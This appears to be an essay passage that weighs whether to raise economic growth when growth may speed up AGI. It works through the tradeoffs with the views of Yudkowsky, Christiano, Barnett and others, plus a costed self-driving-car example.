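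Direct measures also face serious objections. A careful company that stops may let a less careful one overtake it. Cowen has raised this worry about countries, and Applied Divinity Studies answered that it is also a reason to work hard on international cooperation. A cap on training could create a hardware overhang unless it also limited chip production. Barnett objects to the coercion that a broad slowdown would require. A slower economy avoids some of these problems because it slows every competitor, but it does so by making everyone poorer.

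### Whether to pass up a chance to raise growth

Yudkowsky asked whether a good person should seize or avoid opportunities to raise growth. One commenter suspected status quo bias and asked whether that person would take opportunities to *lower* growth if it were already two percentage points higher. The commenter had found a real weakness, because the current growth rate is unlikely to be the safest one by coincidence. Yudkowsky could answer that deliberately making people poorer is different from declining to make them richer, especially when the benefit is so uncertain.

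If his own example, a national network of self-driving electric cars, permanently raised American output by 0.1%, the gain would be worth about $30 billion a year. If AI compute rose in proportion, AGI would arrive about five hours earlier, and safety researchers would lose about 0.02% of their work. One extra researcher working quarter-time could make up that loss. At $300,000 a year for a full-time researcher, this would cost about $75,000 in the first year, and more as the field grows.

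Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's premises could therefore build the network and pay for the extra safety work. Refusing makes sense only if money can't buy more safety progress, or if the project speeds up AI much more than the rest of the economy. Self-driving cars might speed up AI that much, since companies would have to improve AI to build them. A network that used existing software would be a better project than one that depended on a breakthrough in machine learning.

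Christiano would tell Yudkowsky to go ahead with the project, because he expects the other benefits of growth to outweigh a tiny effect on AI. Halstead's reasoning supports the project most clearly if it is in a poor country. Progress advocates would support it almost anywhere, and Barnett would welcome the boost to AI as a further benefit. Coefficient Giving supports growth and funds safety separately.

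These positions conflict most over projects that mainly expand compute. Barnett would support a law that doubled the pace of data-centre construction, partly because it would bring AGI sooner. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's premise about compute should decline to support such a law, or insist on safety conditions first. Voters may not be able to reject data-centre expansion separately, since a candidate who promises faster housing permits may promise them for data centres too.
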